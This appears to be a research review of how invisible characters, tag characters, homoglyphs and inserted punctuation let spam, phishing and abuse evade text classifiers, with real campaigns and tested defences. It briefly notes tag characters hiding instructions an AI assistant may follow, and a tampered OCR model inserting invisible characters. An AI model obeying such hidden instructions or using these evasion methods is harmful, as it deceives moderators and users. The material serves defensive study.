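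Kang and colleagues inserted only visible punctuation, so their test doesn't show whether OpenAI's service removes zero-width characters. Hartmann and colleagues note that the service also filters hate speech in ChatGPT. Classifiers that screen chatbot prompts are also vulnerable to altered characters.

### How platforms use the scores

All these tests examine only the service's output, and each platform decides what to do with it. Hartmann and colleagues describe several ways platforms use that output. Some show the score to a moderator who makes every decision, while others act automatically on clear cases and send only those near the threshold to a person. Small sites may remove everything above the threshold without human review, although Jigsaw advises against this. Platforms can also take milder steps than deleting a post, such as adding a warning or not recommending it to other users.

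The size of the drop in score matters much more on a site with two thresholds than on a site with one. For example, a site might remove comments that score above 0.9, send those between 0.7 and 0.9 to a moderator and publish the rest. If a zero-width character lowers an insult's score from 0.95 to 0.84, the comment avoids automatic removal but goes to a moderator, who sees the insult without any visible change. A full stop that lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.02, as in one of the 2017 examples, gets the comment published without human review.

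Perspective's documentation explains what different scores mean and gives advice on thresholds, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the other services largely leave customers to interpret scores and set thresholds themselves.

### Changing and closing services

A customer may not know when a service has changed. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI do not fully disclose which model they use or when they update it. The researchers repeated their main experiments after about three months and got consistent results, so the services did not change noticeably over that period. This consistency supports the findings of a short study, but it gives a platform much less reason to rely on a test from several years ago.

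Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will close after 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help customers move to another service. The closure affects many sites, since Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

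In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among users of the Discourse forum software, one forum owner describes disabling the Perspective plugin, and others recommend replacing it with general language models combined with the software's automation tools. A forum that switches gets a different tokenizer, different cleaning rules and usually no score to compare with its old threshold. Its owner would have to test the new system on altered text from the beginning.

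## Altered characters in real spam and abuse

In September 2026, Microsoft described a phishing campaign that had sent millions of emails with an invisible character inside words such as "funding". The emails offered business loans and lines of credit. The campaign shows that bulk senders use invisible characters on a large scale, but it is much weaker evidence that the characters work.

### Tag characters in loan emails

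The sender used a tag character. Tag characters are a Unicode block (U+E0000 to U+E007F) that includes an invisible counterpart for every printable character in basic English text. They were originally meant to mark the language of a text, a use that has largely died out. They became well known again through AI security research, which showed that an attacker could use them to write whole instructions that a person can't see but an AI assistant may read and follow.

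Microsoft found the campaign while searching email for hidden instructions of this kind. The emails it examined contained no instructions. They used a single tag character to split a word, so a filter received "fun", an invisible character and "ding". A zero-width space would have had the same effect, and BERT's standard cleaning would delete either character.

Microsoft's detection rule flagged emails that contained tag characters, apart from a few harmless uses such as certain flag emojis. It flagged about 21,000 messages on Sunday 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign almost stopped at weekends, but counts had also been low on the preceding weekdays, so the start of the working week explains only a small part of the jump.

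In the busiest phase, the rule flagged between 1 million and 2.37 million messages each weekday, with the peak on 26 February. The technology news site TNW notes in *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* that Microsoft's post also gives 11 February as a peak. That date comes from a chart covering only the week before and the week after the jump, so both dates can be right. Weekday volume had fallen by about 80% by late March. It dropped sharply after 15 May, with some activity until mid-June.

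About 96% of the flagged messages came from senders with finance-themed domain names. On 9 February there were 148 of these domains. The busiest accounted for about 2% of that day's messages and the 20 busiest for about a third, so blocking a few domains would have stopped few of the messages. Most of the emails were sent through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing company, which made them look more like ordinary marketing.

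### What the 99% figure leaves open

Microsoft says its email security service, Defender for Office 365, flagged over 99% of the messages using methods that did not depend on catching the tag character, including sender reputation checks, link checks and machine-learning classifiers. TNW concludes that the evasion failed.

The campaign seems to have failed against Defender as a whole, but the figure doesn't show whether the tag character helped emails get past the text classifiers, because Microsoft doesn't say how many messages each layer flagged. A classifier could have missed most of the emails without changing the total much if the reputation checks caught them.

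Microsoft also gives no detection rate for the periods before February and after May, when the wider campaign ran without tag characters, so the altered emails can't be compared with unaltered ones. If the other layers had flagged 99.9% of the unaltered emails and 99% of the altered ones, the tag character would have increased the miss rate tenfold, even though both detection rates are high. If they had flagged only 98% of the unaltered emails, the altered ones would have been caught more often.

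On the busiest day, a miss rate just below 1% would have meant as many as 23,700 missed messages, although the tag-character rule may have caught some of them.

ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system gives a message the same verdict whether or not it contains invisible characters, and treats heavy use of them as suspicious. If this was already true in February, ActiveCampaign's system would have let the emails through even without the tag character.

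The sender may have known more about the results than Microsoft's readers do, because ActiveCampaign replaces the links in an email with its own tracking links, which record clicks. A sender with access to those records could have compared responses to altered and unaltered emails. The sender may have kept using the tag character for three months because it helped, perhaps with other email providers, or only because leaving it in took no effort.

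Microsoft's count covers only tag characters in email that Defender processed. It would have fallen if the sender had switched to zero-width spaces, even if the new emails were getting through. Microsoft also doesn't give the total number of emails that Defender scanned, so the count can't show what share of all phishing contained tag characters.

### Earlier phishing emails

A case from November 2018 is better evidence of successful evasion, though of a link checker rather than a text classifier. Avanan, an email security company, scanned its customers' messages after Microsoft's filters had processed them, so it could see what those filters had missed. It found phishing emails with zero-width characters inside their links.

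Office 365, Microsoft's email and office software, did not recognise the altered text as a link, so it neither checked the link's reputation nor replaced the link with one that Microsoft could check when the recipient clicked. The altered links still worked, and one took recipients to a copy of the Chase Bank website that collected passwords.

Avanan demonstrated the weakness by sending the same malicious link to an Office 365 inbox with and without the invisible characters. Microsoft's account of the 2026 campaign lacks this comparison, although a demonstration with one link can't show how often the method worked. Avanan says it told Microsoft about the weakness on 10 November and that Microsoft had fixed it by 9 January 2019. The Hacker News (2019) reported the weakness that month.

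Avanan saw attempts against more than 90% of its Office 365 customers. That figure counts organisations, so a company that received one altered link counts as much as one that received thousands. Avanan also had a commercial reason to publicise the gap, because it sold a service that catches what Microsoft misses.

In an August 2021 report on phishing techniques, Microsoft described a "steady increase over time" in the use of two other invisible characters. The soft hyphen (U+00AD) marks where a word may break at the end of a line, and the word joiner (U+2060) prevents a line break. Some senders put soft hyphens between all the letters of a heading. The reader saw a hyphen only if the window was so narrow that a word had to break.

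Other senders put invisible characters in every word of an email. The report does not give the number of these emails that got through. It also tracks the characters, which have legitimate uses, so some of the increase may have been unrelated to phishing.

Microsoft found a related method that needs no special characters. Senders added ordinary letters to a word and set the font size of those letters to zero. If a filter strips the formatting and keeps the text, its classifier receives letters that the reader can't see. In July 2021, Defender blocked a campaign that used this method in fake voicemail notifications.

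*An unusual "shy z-wasp" phishing* (Kopriva, 2025) traces the use of soft hyphens in malicious email back to at least 2010. It also describes a new phishing email that arrived in a mailbox at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online threats. The email had zero-width joiners in its title and soft hyphens in the rest of the text.

Another email reached the centre's mailbox later that year with soft hyphens in both its subject line and its text. Kopriva (2025), in *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line*, noticed the email because its subject looked strange in Outlook's message list, although it looked normal in the opened email. A character that one part of a program hides may therefore be noticeable in another. Kopriva considers invisible characters common in the text of phishing emails but unusual in subject lines. The two emails show that people were still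 using the method 15 years later, though they are too few to show how common it is.

### Lookalike letters in Bitcoin scams

Scam emails also contain lookalike letters, often many of them. *BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 262,258 emails that people reported between May 2017 and January 2022 to a website about Bitcoin fraud. Some threatened to send a compromising video to all the recipient's contacts unless the recipient paid.

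The researchers removed emails in other languages and divided the rest into 325,580 sentences. Lookalike characters appeared in 26,591 of them, or 8.2%. In those sentences, the senders altered 58% of the words and 26% of the characters.

The altered sentences fell into three main groups:

- In the first, lookalikes made up about 8% of the characters, and many were vowels with accents.
- In the second, they made up about a third, and many were Greek letters.
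- In the third, they made up about two-thirds and came from many scripts, including Armenian.

Some scammers altered about as many letters as Eger and Benz did at the highest level of their benchmark, so even that level resembles some real abuse. The altered letters can make a blackmail email look odd, but it can still frighten the recipient.

The words senders altered most often included "you", "to" and "the". Lee and colleagues suggest that senders avoid altering important words too heavily. A simpler explanation is that these are among the most common words in English, so they would also top the list if a program chose which words to alter at random.

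The 8.2% figure leaves out several kinds of alteration. The researchers deleted zero-width characters and soft hyphens before counting. They then looked for sentences with characters outside the basic English set, so they would have missed a full stop inside a word or a zero in place of an o. The figure also depends on what people chose to report. A single campaign using lookalike letters could have raised the share by prompting thousands of extra reports, even if most scammers had changed nothing.

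### A sample of real messages

Insults and advertisements on social platforms may be altered differently from phishing emails. Before testing commercial services in *MTTM*, Wang and colleagues examined 2,000 real messages to learn how people tried to evade moderation. The messages came from four existing collections: English tweets, spam texts reported on a British forum, comments from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and abusive or sexual posts from the Chinese internet.

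Three people read every message and decided whether it was toxic and whether the writer had deliberately altered it to evade moderation. By majority vote, 1,476 messages were toxic, and 121 of those (8.2%) were deliberately altered. The 8.2% in the Bitcoin emails is the share of sentences with lookalikes, while this figure covers messages with many kinds of alteration, so the match is a coincidence.

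The table shows the alterations in the 121 messages. The numbers in the last column follow from the percentages.

| Alteration | Share | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Word replaced with one that sounds similar | 36.4% | 44 |
| Word abbreviated | 15.7% | 19 |
| Word translated into another language | 14.9% | 18 |
| Extra characters inserted | 13.2% | 16 |
| Lookalike character | 12.3% | 15 |
| Character masked with a symbol | 7.4% | 9 |
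| Space inserted | 6.6% | 8 |
| Character split into lookalike parts | 5.0% | 6 |
| Characters swapped | 4.1% | 5 |
| Toxic text surrounded by harmless text | 2.5% | 3 |
| Characters combined into one lookalike | 0.8% | 1 |

The shares add up to 118.9%, so some messages must appear in more than one row. This conflicts with the paper's statement that the researchers assigned each ambiguous case to one category at random. They may have used random assignment only when a single alteration fitted two categories, and counted a message twice if it contained two different alterations.

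Sound-based replacements, such as "nite" for "night", were almost three times as common as inserted characters. The seven rows for alterations that change characters without replacing the word add up to 60. These alterations therefore affected at most about 4% of the toxic messages, and fewer if some messages were counted more than once.

Deliberate evasion is hard to recognise from the text alone. Many people use abbreviations like "nite" in text messages out of habit, so some of the 121 writers may not have been thinking about a filter. But the readers presumably saw the messages as ordinary text on a screen, so they would have missed any message whose only alteration was an invisible character. The messages may therefore have contained invisible characters, even though the table has no row for them.

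The sample also can't show how much of a platform's traffic contains altered characters. About three-quarters of the messages were toxic, far more than on a typical platform, because the researchers drew on collections of spam and abuse. The results combine Chinese and English messages, and the paper doesn't give separate figures for English. Chinese has many words that sound alike, which may have increased the share of sound-based replacements.

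### Spellings in online comments

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) searched a much larger set of 18.3 million texts for unusual spellings. The texts included comments from Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites, Twitter posts, and search queries. They chose collections with offensive or sensitive material because these seemed likely to include altered words.

Their program gave each word a code based on its sound and treated certain lookalikes, such as 0 and o, as the same letter. It then grouped words that had the same code and differed by only a few characters, such as "dirty" and "dirrrty". This produced more than 600,000 spellings.

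The total is the number of different spellings, including variations in capital letters. It doesn't show how many people used them or whether any got past a filter. Many writers probably wanted emphasis or humour, for example when they repeated a letter or capitalised an insult inside a longer word. The collection would also include accidental misspellings.

The researchers also tested whether the alterations in laboratory attacks resemble those people make. They altered offensive words with three attack programs and searched real comments for the exact results. DeepWordBug and TextBugger make the edits described earlier, and VIPER is the lookalike attack from Eger and colleagues' *Text Processing Like Humans Do*. On Reddit, they searched for altered forms of five words and counted a spelling only if at least 50 people had used it. On news sites, they searched 34 million comments for altered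 forms of more than 3,000 words.

| Program | Spellings found on Reddit | Spellings found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |

Of the spellings that Le and colleagues collected from people, 82.4% met the test on Reddit and 55.7% appeared in the news comments. The lookalikes that laboratory programs produce were therefore rare in ordinary comments, at least for offensive words.

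An exact match is a strict test, though, because altering characters can be common even when each altered spelling is rare. A sender can replace an o with dozens of characters, and two people who use different ones produce different spellings. The altered sentences in *BitAbuse* contained 261,460 altered words in 37,726 different spellings, so each spelling appeared about seven times on average.

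A scammer can alter an email with a program and send it thousands of times, but someone typing a single comment is more likely to repeat a letter or spell a word by its sound. Results from phishing emails are therefore a poor guide to abuse on social platforms.

Le and colleagues used the collected spellings to test Perspective on 200 toxic comments. It recognised about 95% of the comments as toxic when they were unaltered, 90% when a quarter of the words were replaced with these spellings, and 82% when half were. They chose the words at random, so this is roughly what might happen if people altered their comments without targeting particular words.

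When the researchers combined their spellings with TextBugger's and searched for the most damaging replacements, the figure fell to 12%. Spellings that people really use can therefore do great damage, but most of the damage in this test came from the search.

### Which messages get counted

These counts include only altered messages that were detected, and successful evasions are often the hardest to detect. Suppose senders try two alterations in 1,000 messages each, and a filter catches 900 messages with the first and 100 with the second. The first alteration would appear nine times as often in the filter's records, although senders used both equally often and the second worked much better.

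Reports from recipients would give the opposite impression, because people mostly report what reaches them. If they reported every message that got through, there would be 100 reports of the first alteration and 900 of the second. The Bitcoin emails come from such reports, so they may overrepresent alterations that filters missed. A researcher from the security company Fortra describes a similar bias in Channel Insider's *Fortra Warns Scripted Sparrow is Scaling Global BEC Attacks*, about fraudulent business emails. He says researchers see "the stuff that makes it through all of the filters".

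Microsoft's rule for tag characters avoids part of this problem because it looks for the characters themselves, whether or not another layer has flagged the message. But it can find only the characters it was written to detect. Microsoft wrote the rule because of research into attacks on AI assistants, so a similar campaign a few years earlier might not have appeared in any count.

Outside researchers who collect public comments never see those that a platform's filter blocks before publication, and they may also miss those that moderators delete quickly. Researchers often build collections of abuse by searching for known offensive words, and an altered spelling can hide a comment from that search as well as from a keyword filter. A collection can therefore contain few altered comments even if many people post them.

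The two studies of social posts, *MTTM* and *Perturbations in the Wild*, do not measure how often real altered posts got past a platform's filter. That would require a random sample of all submitted posts, including those the platform blocked. People would have to judge which posts were harmful, and software would have to check the stored characters for changes that people can't see. The evasion rate would be the share of harmful altered posts that the platform published. Comparing it with the rate for similar unaltered posts would show how much the alterations helped.

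Outsiders can't take a sample that includes blocked posts because they don't see them. A platform could, but its usual count of removed posts wouldn't show how common altered posts are. If removals of altered posts doubled, the filter might have improved, or people might have altered twice as many posts.

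## Trials of defences and their costs

A platform can defend against altered messages by cleaning the text before scoring it, reading it as an image, training the classifier on altered examples or treating unusual characters as suspicious. Each defence works better against some alterations than others, and most also affect people who use the same characters for ordinary reasons.

### Removing invisible characters

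The simplest defence deletes any character on a list of invisible characters before the text reaches the classifier, so that "fun" and "ding" become "funding" again. Microsoft recommends doing this before any check for keywords or patterns. *Bad Characters* gives similar advice, and adds that an application that has to keep the characters should add them to its tokenizer's vocabulary so that they don't produce unknown tokens, though they would still split words.

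Some products evidently lack this step. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* measured how much spam the filters in three messaging apps caught.

| App | Unaltered | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

Deleting the invisible characters would have restored the original messages and therefore the original detection rates. The researchers told the developers about the results six months before publication but had received no reply by the time they published.

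Deleting a reordering control leaves the letters in the wrong order, so *Bad Characters* recommends applying Unicode's display rules instead, which put the letters in the order a reader sees. When a backspace is deleted, the character it would have erased must be deleted too. A filter for text messages may not need the reordering step, because in the SMS study the sender's messaging app corrupted the control before the message left the phone.

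### Normalisation and lookalike tables

NFKC, a Unicode normalisation form, fixes some altered letters but not the most troublesome ones. The table shows its effect on "cat" in full-width letters, which are used in East Asian typesetting, and on "cat" with a Cyrillic а.

| Word | Code points before | Code points after NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| ｃａｔ (full-width) | FF43 FF41 FF54 | 0063 0061 0074 |
| cаt (Cyrillic а) | 0063 0430 0074 | 0063 0430 0074 |

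Unicode's NFKC normalisation converts the full-width ａ to the Latin a but leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged, because Unicode defines it as a separate letter. Replacing the Cyrillic letter with the Latin one requires a separate table of lookalikes.

The Unicode Consortium publishes two lists that could serve as a starting point. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* explains that one contains characters that fonts are meant to draw identically, and the other contains characters that people commonly confuse. The second list is much longer, but it is designed for checking whether two strings look alike and is unsuitable for cleaning text. It maps m to the pair rn, for example, so "modern" becomes "rnodern". This does no harm in a comparison, where both strings are converted the same way, but a classifier trained on ordinary English would not recognise the word.

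Software also has to decide which words to convert. The Russian word сор ("litter") consists entirely of letters with Latin lookalikes, so a table applied to every word would turn it into the English "cop". Converting only words that contain Latin letters avoids this, but it misses English words written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes. To catch those, the software would have to consider the language of the surrounding text. *Bad Characters* describes homoglyphs as perhaps the hardest of its four alterations to defend against, partly because Unicode is so large.

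### One word through the cleaning steps

Suppose someone writes "Hello" with a Cyrillic capital Н, a full-width e and a zero-width space between the two l's. Cleaning the text in a sensible order restores the word in four steps.

| Step | Code points |
|---|---|
| Text as received | 041D FF45 006C 200B 006C 006F |
| Delete the invisible character | 041D FF45 006C 006C 006F |
| Apply NFKC | 041D **0065** 006C 006C 006F |
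| Replace lookalikes | **0048** 0065 006C 006C 006F |
| Convert to lower case | **0068** 0065 006C 006C 006F |

Invisible characters should be deleted first, because one between a letter and a separate accent can stop NFKC from combining the two into one character. NFKC should run before the lookalike table because the two disagree about 31 characters, according to paultendo. For example, NFKC converts the old long s (ſ) to s, while the Consortium's table converts it to f, so "ſilly" becomes "silly" if NFKC runs first and "filly" if the table does.

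Lower-casing has to come after the lookalike step. Cyrillic Н looks like a Latin H, but its lower-case form, н, doesn't look like h. If the software lower-cased the word first, the table, which matches letters by appearance, wouldn't convert н to h.

The platform should clean a copy of each message for the classifier and keep the original for readers and moderators. The original also preserves evidence, because the number and kind of characters removed may be a reason to examine the message more closely.

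### Inserted punctuation and spaces

Full stops and spaces are harder to clean than invisible characters because ordinary English needs them, so the software has to guess which ones belong. Joining every run of single letters would repair "h e l l o" but would also turn "plan A I like" into "plan AI like". Deleting a mark whenever the result is a listed word would produce "funding" from "We had fun. Ding the bell on your way out". Joining two pieces only when neither is a word would miss "hel lo", because "lo" is a word.

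A platform could score both the original text and a version with the suspicious marks removed, then act on the higher score. This would catch more altered messages, but it could also flag more harmless ones, because either score could exceed the threshold.

### What cleaning costs ordinary writers

Deleting every joiner is safe in most English text, but it can change a word in Persian or how neighbouring consonants combine in Hindi and other Indic languages. It is better to delete joiners between Latin letters and keep them between letters of a script that uses them.

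Many emoji also depend on invisible characters. The woman scientist is a woman and a microscope with a zero-width joiner between them, so deleting the joiner leaves two separate pictures. The flag of Wales is a plain black flag followed by invisible tag characters that spell "gbwls". The flags of England and Scotland are built the same way, so deleting the tag characters turns all three into the same black flag. If the platform cleans only the classifier's copy, readers still see the right flag.

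NFKC can change numbers. It turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so 10² becomes 102. This would rarely affect a toxicity score but could cause errors in a filter that looks for prices or phone numbers.

A rule that blocks any word with letters from two alphabets would block some legitimate messages. Russian speakers sometimes add Cyrillic endings to Latin abbreviations, as in "SMSка", an informal word for a text message, and scientists use the Greek μ in units such as μm. A lookalike table does less damage, but it could change the last letter of "SMSка" from Cyrillic to Latin and make the word unfamiliar to a Russian classifier.

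### Reading the text as an image

To counter alterations that readers can't see, a platform can classify the text as displayed. The software draws the message as an image, uses optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the image back into text, and passes the result to the existing classifier, which needs no retraining.

*Bad Characters* tested OCR as a defence for an English-to-French translation model from Facebook, using the 500 altered sentences it had already produced for each type of alteration. OCR stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used homoglyphs. The OCR program misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters, so the defence became less effective as the number of homoglyphs rose.

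Using optical character recognition (OCR) as a defence lowered translation quality on unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because OCR misread some of the text. Quality was measured by BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a reference version. This doesn't measure how much accuracy a toxicity classifier would lose. A classifier only has to choose a category, so many misread letters wouldn't change its output, but one in the middle of an insult might.

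Small visible marks can mislead OCR defences. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) protected IBM's toxicity classifier with TrOCR, an OCR model from Microsoft. They then attacked the combined system with combining marks, which are Unicode characters that add an accent to the letter before them, using the same kind of search as *Bad Characters* and up to five marks per text. The system's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 31.8%, and two marks were enough to bring it below 50%.

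In a survey with 194 usable responses, between 93.8% and 99.0% of participants correctly labelled each of six sentences that the protected classifier had misclassified. The researchers hand-picked short sentences, so longer texts with more marks might be harder to read.

Deleting combining marks before drawing the text stops this attack completely, according to Boucher and colleagues, but it also removes accents that distinguish words. Without accents, the French words pêcheur ("fisherman") and pécheur ("sinner") are spelled the same. Unicode can store é as a single character or as e followed by a combining accent, and the deletion changes only the second form. NFKC merges the second form into the single character, so deleting combining marks after NFKC would miss that accent.

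A platform could instead train the OCR model on text with stray marks. Boucher and colleagues warn that the model might then learn to recognise characters that people can no longer read, so it could flag messages that no one can understand.

Image reading also takes more computing and engineering than a lookup table. The operator has to choose a font and size, and divide long messages into pieces that fit the image without splitting words. The operator also has to be able to trust the OCR model. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes how someone can tamper with such a model during training so that it adds invisible characters to its output, so it makes sense to delete them after OCR as well as before.

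Microsoft's email filter can also use OCR to read messages. Microsoft gives no figures for what OCR catches on its own, so the laboratory trials remain the best evidence.

### Retraining on altered examples

Retraining teaches the classifier to recognise altered words without changing the text it receives. In *MTTM*, Wang and colleagues trained a BERT model to detect abusive tweets. They then altered tweets to find versions the model missed, added 300 of these to the training data, labelled as toxic, and retrained the model.

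The table shows the error finding rate for each alteration.

| Alteration | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike character | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Character split into lookalike parts | 49.5% | 1.4% |
| Extra character inserted | 56.1% | 2.5% |
| Character masked with an asterisk | 43.9% | 2.5% |
| Characters swapped | 45.6% | 3.0% |
| Space inserted | 71.3% | 2.0% |

Accuracy on the unaltered test set fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%. The results for inserted characters and spaces are especially useful because those alterations are hard to remove from the text.

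But the test was easier than it looks. As in the tests of commercial services, the program altered only 20 words, and for lookalikes it always chose the closest match it could find. Each word therefore had roughly one lookalike spelling, so the model could have memorised most of these spellings from the 300 examples. Inserted characters varied more, because the program placed them at random. To test whether the model had learned anything more general, the researchers would have had to alter different words after retraining.

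The model may also have learned to treat odd spelling as abuse, since all 300 new examples were toxic. The accuracy figure wouldn't show this, because the program hadn't altered any of the harmless tweets in that test.

### Alterations missing from the training data

A sender can respond to retraining by switching to a different alteration. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tested this by training one BERT model on spam with inserted letters or invisible characters, and another on all nine alterations in the study. The table shows how much altered spam these two models and the original model caught, using only alterations that the first model was not trained on.

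| Alteration | Original model | Partly trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space inserted | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Letter deleted | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Letters swapped | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Digit or symbol for a letter | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Homoglyph | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |
| Letters reordered | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |

The researchers conclude that training carries over almost perfectly to similar alterations but much less well to homoglyphs. The partly trained model was at most 2.3 points behind the fully trained one on the visible alterations, compared with 19.8 points on homoglyphs.

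That comparison makes the training on visible alterations look more effective than it was, because the original model already caught at least 94% of those messages. Partial training achieved only half of the possible improvement for inserted spaces. It achieved about two-thirds for homoglyphs, but the starting point was so low that a fifth of the altered spam still got through. The test used only 300 spam messages, so a gap of 2.3 points is about seven messages.

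Surprisingly, training on other alterations gave some protection against homoglyphs. Every altered example in the training data was spam, so the model may have learned to treat broken words as a sign of spam. This would help it catch new alterations, but would also make it more likely to flag messages from people who write unusual words for ordinary reasons.

The fully trained model wrongly flagged 0.82% of legitimate messages, up from 0.30% for the original model. If 5% of all messages are spam, about one in seven messages the fully trained model flags would be legitimate, compared with about one in 18 for the original.

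Kang and colleagues found much weaker transfer between alterations. They trained a BERT model on one type of altered comment at a time and tested it on the others. It did well on the type it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped on almost all the others, often to about the level of guessing. They altered harmless comments as well as toxic ones, so a model couldn't score well just by treating odd spelling as toxic.

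Their own system, ContiGuard, keeps learning as new alterations appear. It has three main parts:

- A large language model suggests what the altered text might mean and points out possible signs of toxicity. The classifier combines this with the text itself.
- The training strengthens features that separate toxic from harmless text and weakens those that don't.
- The system keeps a few examples of earlier alterations and trains on them again, so that it doesn't forget how to recognise them.

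After learning nine alterations in sequence, ContiGuard was 86.5% accurate on average. A model trained on the same sequence without ContiGuard's methods reached 78.3%, and one trained on all the data together reached 85.9%. Removing the language model's suggestions reduced accuracy the most, to 82.0%.

ContiGuard's 86.5% result shows that a platform can train a classifier on new alterations without losing most of what it had already learned. ContiGuard trained on 2,584 examples of each alteration before the test, so the result doesn't show how it would handle one it had never seen. The platform must still notice each new alteration and collect and label examples, and altered messages can get through in the meantime. None of the nine types of alteration used invisible characters, which are easier to delete.

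A test on NoisyHate, a separate collection of altered comments by real people, gives some evidence that the training generalises. ContiGuard scored higher there than on its own test data, and well above the previous best accuracy of 67.2%. However, the alterations were milder and may have included types it had been trained on.

Continual training on one new alteration took about nine minutes with a fifth of the training data. A version that doesn't use the language model when scoring handled about 220 texts a second, which would make it more practical for a busy platform.

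### Combining several classifiers

An alteration that breaks a word for one tokenizer may leave it intact for another, so a platform can run several different classifiers and compare their results. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tested this with seven open models. When a message was flagged if at least one model classified it as spam, the group caught 83.4% of spam with homoglyphs. When more than half the models had to classify it as spam, the group caught only 24.7%, because the homoglyphs caused most of the models to miss it.

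The best combination replaced one of three models with the partly trained BERT model. With the single-vote rule, it caught about 90% of the spam containing homoglyphs (the paper gives both 88.6% and 91.4%).

The single-vote rule also flags every legitimate message that any one of the models flags, so its false-alarm rate is at least as high as the worst model's. One of the seven open models wrongly flagged 13% of legitimate messages, so the group must have wrongly flagged at least that share.

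The researchers' own models raised fewer false alarms, but one member of their original group of three still flagged 2.9% of legitimate messages. If 5% of messages were spam and the group caught nearly all of it, more than a third of flagged messages would be legitimate. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off and recommend stricter voting for traffic such as banking messages and one-time passcodes, where a lost message matters more.

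### Disabling parts of the model

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) changed the classifier without retraining it. BERT and RoBERTa each contain 144 attention heads, small components that combine information from different words. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and checked whether the model did better on attacked text. In a RoBERTa model trained on online comments, disabling one head raised accuracy on the attacked comments by 70.4 percentage points, from almost zero.

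The attack program used the model's internal values to replace whole tokens, for example changing "observations" to "terms". None of the attacks was character-level, so the result doesn't show that the method would help against invisible characters, homoglyphs or inserted punctuation.

The result is also weak evidence that the method would catch more abuse. The researchers attacked 7,400 comments, of which only 583 were toxic, and succeeded with 2,415. At least 1,832 of those must have been harmless comments that the attack made the model flag. A classifier that called everything harmless would have classified at least 76% of those 2,415 comments correctly, more than the model with the disabled head did.

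Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that the head mostly detects toxicity, so disabling it makes the model less likely to flag any comment. When they disabled two heads and tested on sets with 90% toxic comments, accuracy rose by only 9.9 points on attacked text and fell by 36.9 points on unaltered text.

### Rare characters and other warning signs

A filter can treat the alteration itself as a warning sign, even if it can't recover the original word. Tag characters are so rare in ordinary email that Microsoft considers them a strong warning sign. The first version of its detection rule also flagged legitimate messages containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, so Microsoft added exceptions for those emoji.

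Most of the remaining matches before the loan-email campaign were still harmless. They came from email security systems, mailbox providers and researchers who were testing or forwarding messages with tag characters. During the campaign, nearly all matches came from its finance-themed senders. The rule can therefore be very accurate during an attack but mostly wrong at other times, so a sudden rise in matches is better evidence of an attack than a single match.

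Homoglyphs are a weaker warning sign than tag characters because legitimate messages contain Greek and Cyrillic letters much more often. Inserted full stops are weaker still. A platform can reduce false alarms by sending unusual messages to a moderator instead of blocking them, or by acting only when something else about the message is suspicious. For the loan emails, Microsoft recommends looking for tag characters together with the finance-themed sender names.

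Checks on the sender, the links and the volume of messages don't depend on the wording, so altering characters doesn't affect them. But they can still miss spam and abuse. In the SMS study, the researchers registered a new SIM card so that the sender would have no history for a filter to check, and a spammer can do the same. An insult from a long-established account has no suspicious link or unusual volume, so unless somebody reports it, only the text classifier can catch it.
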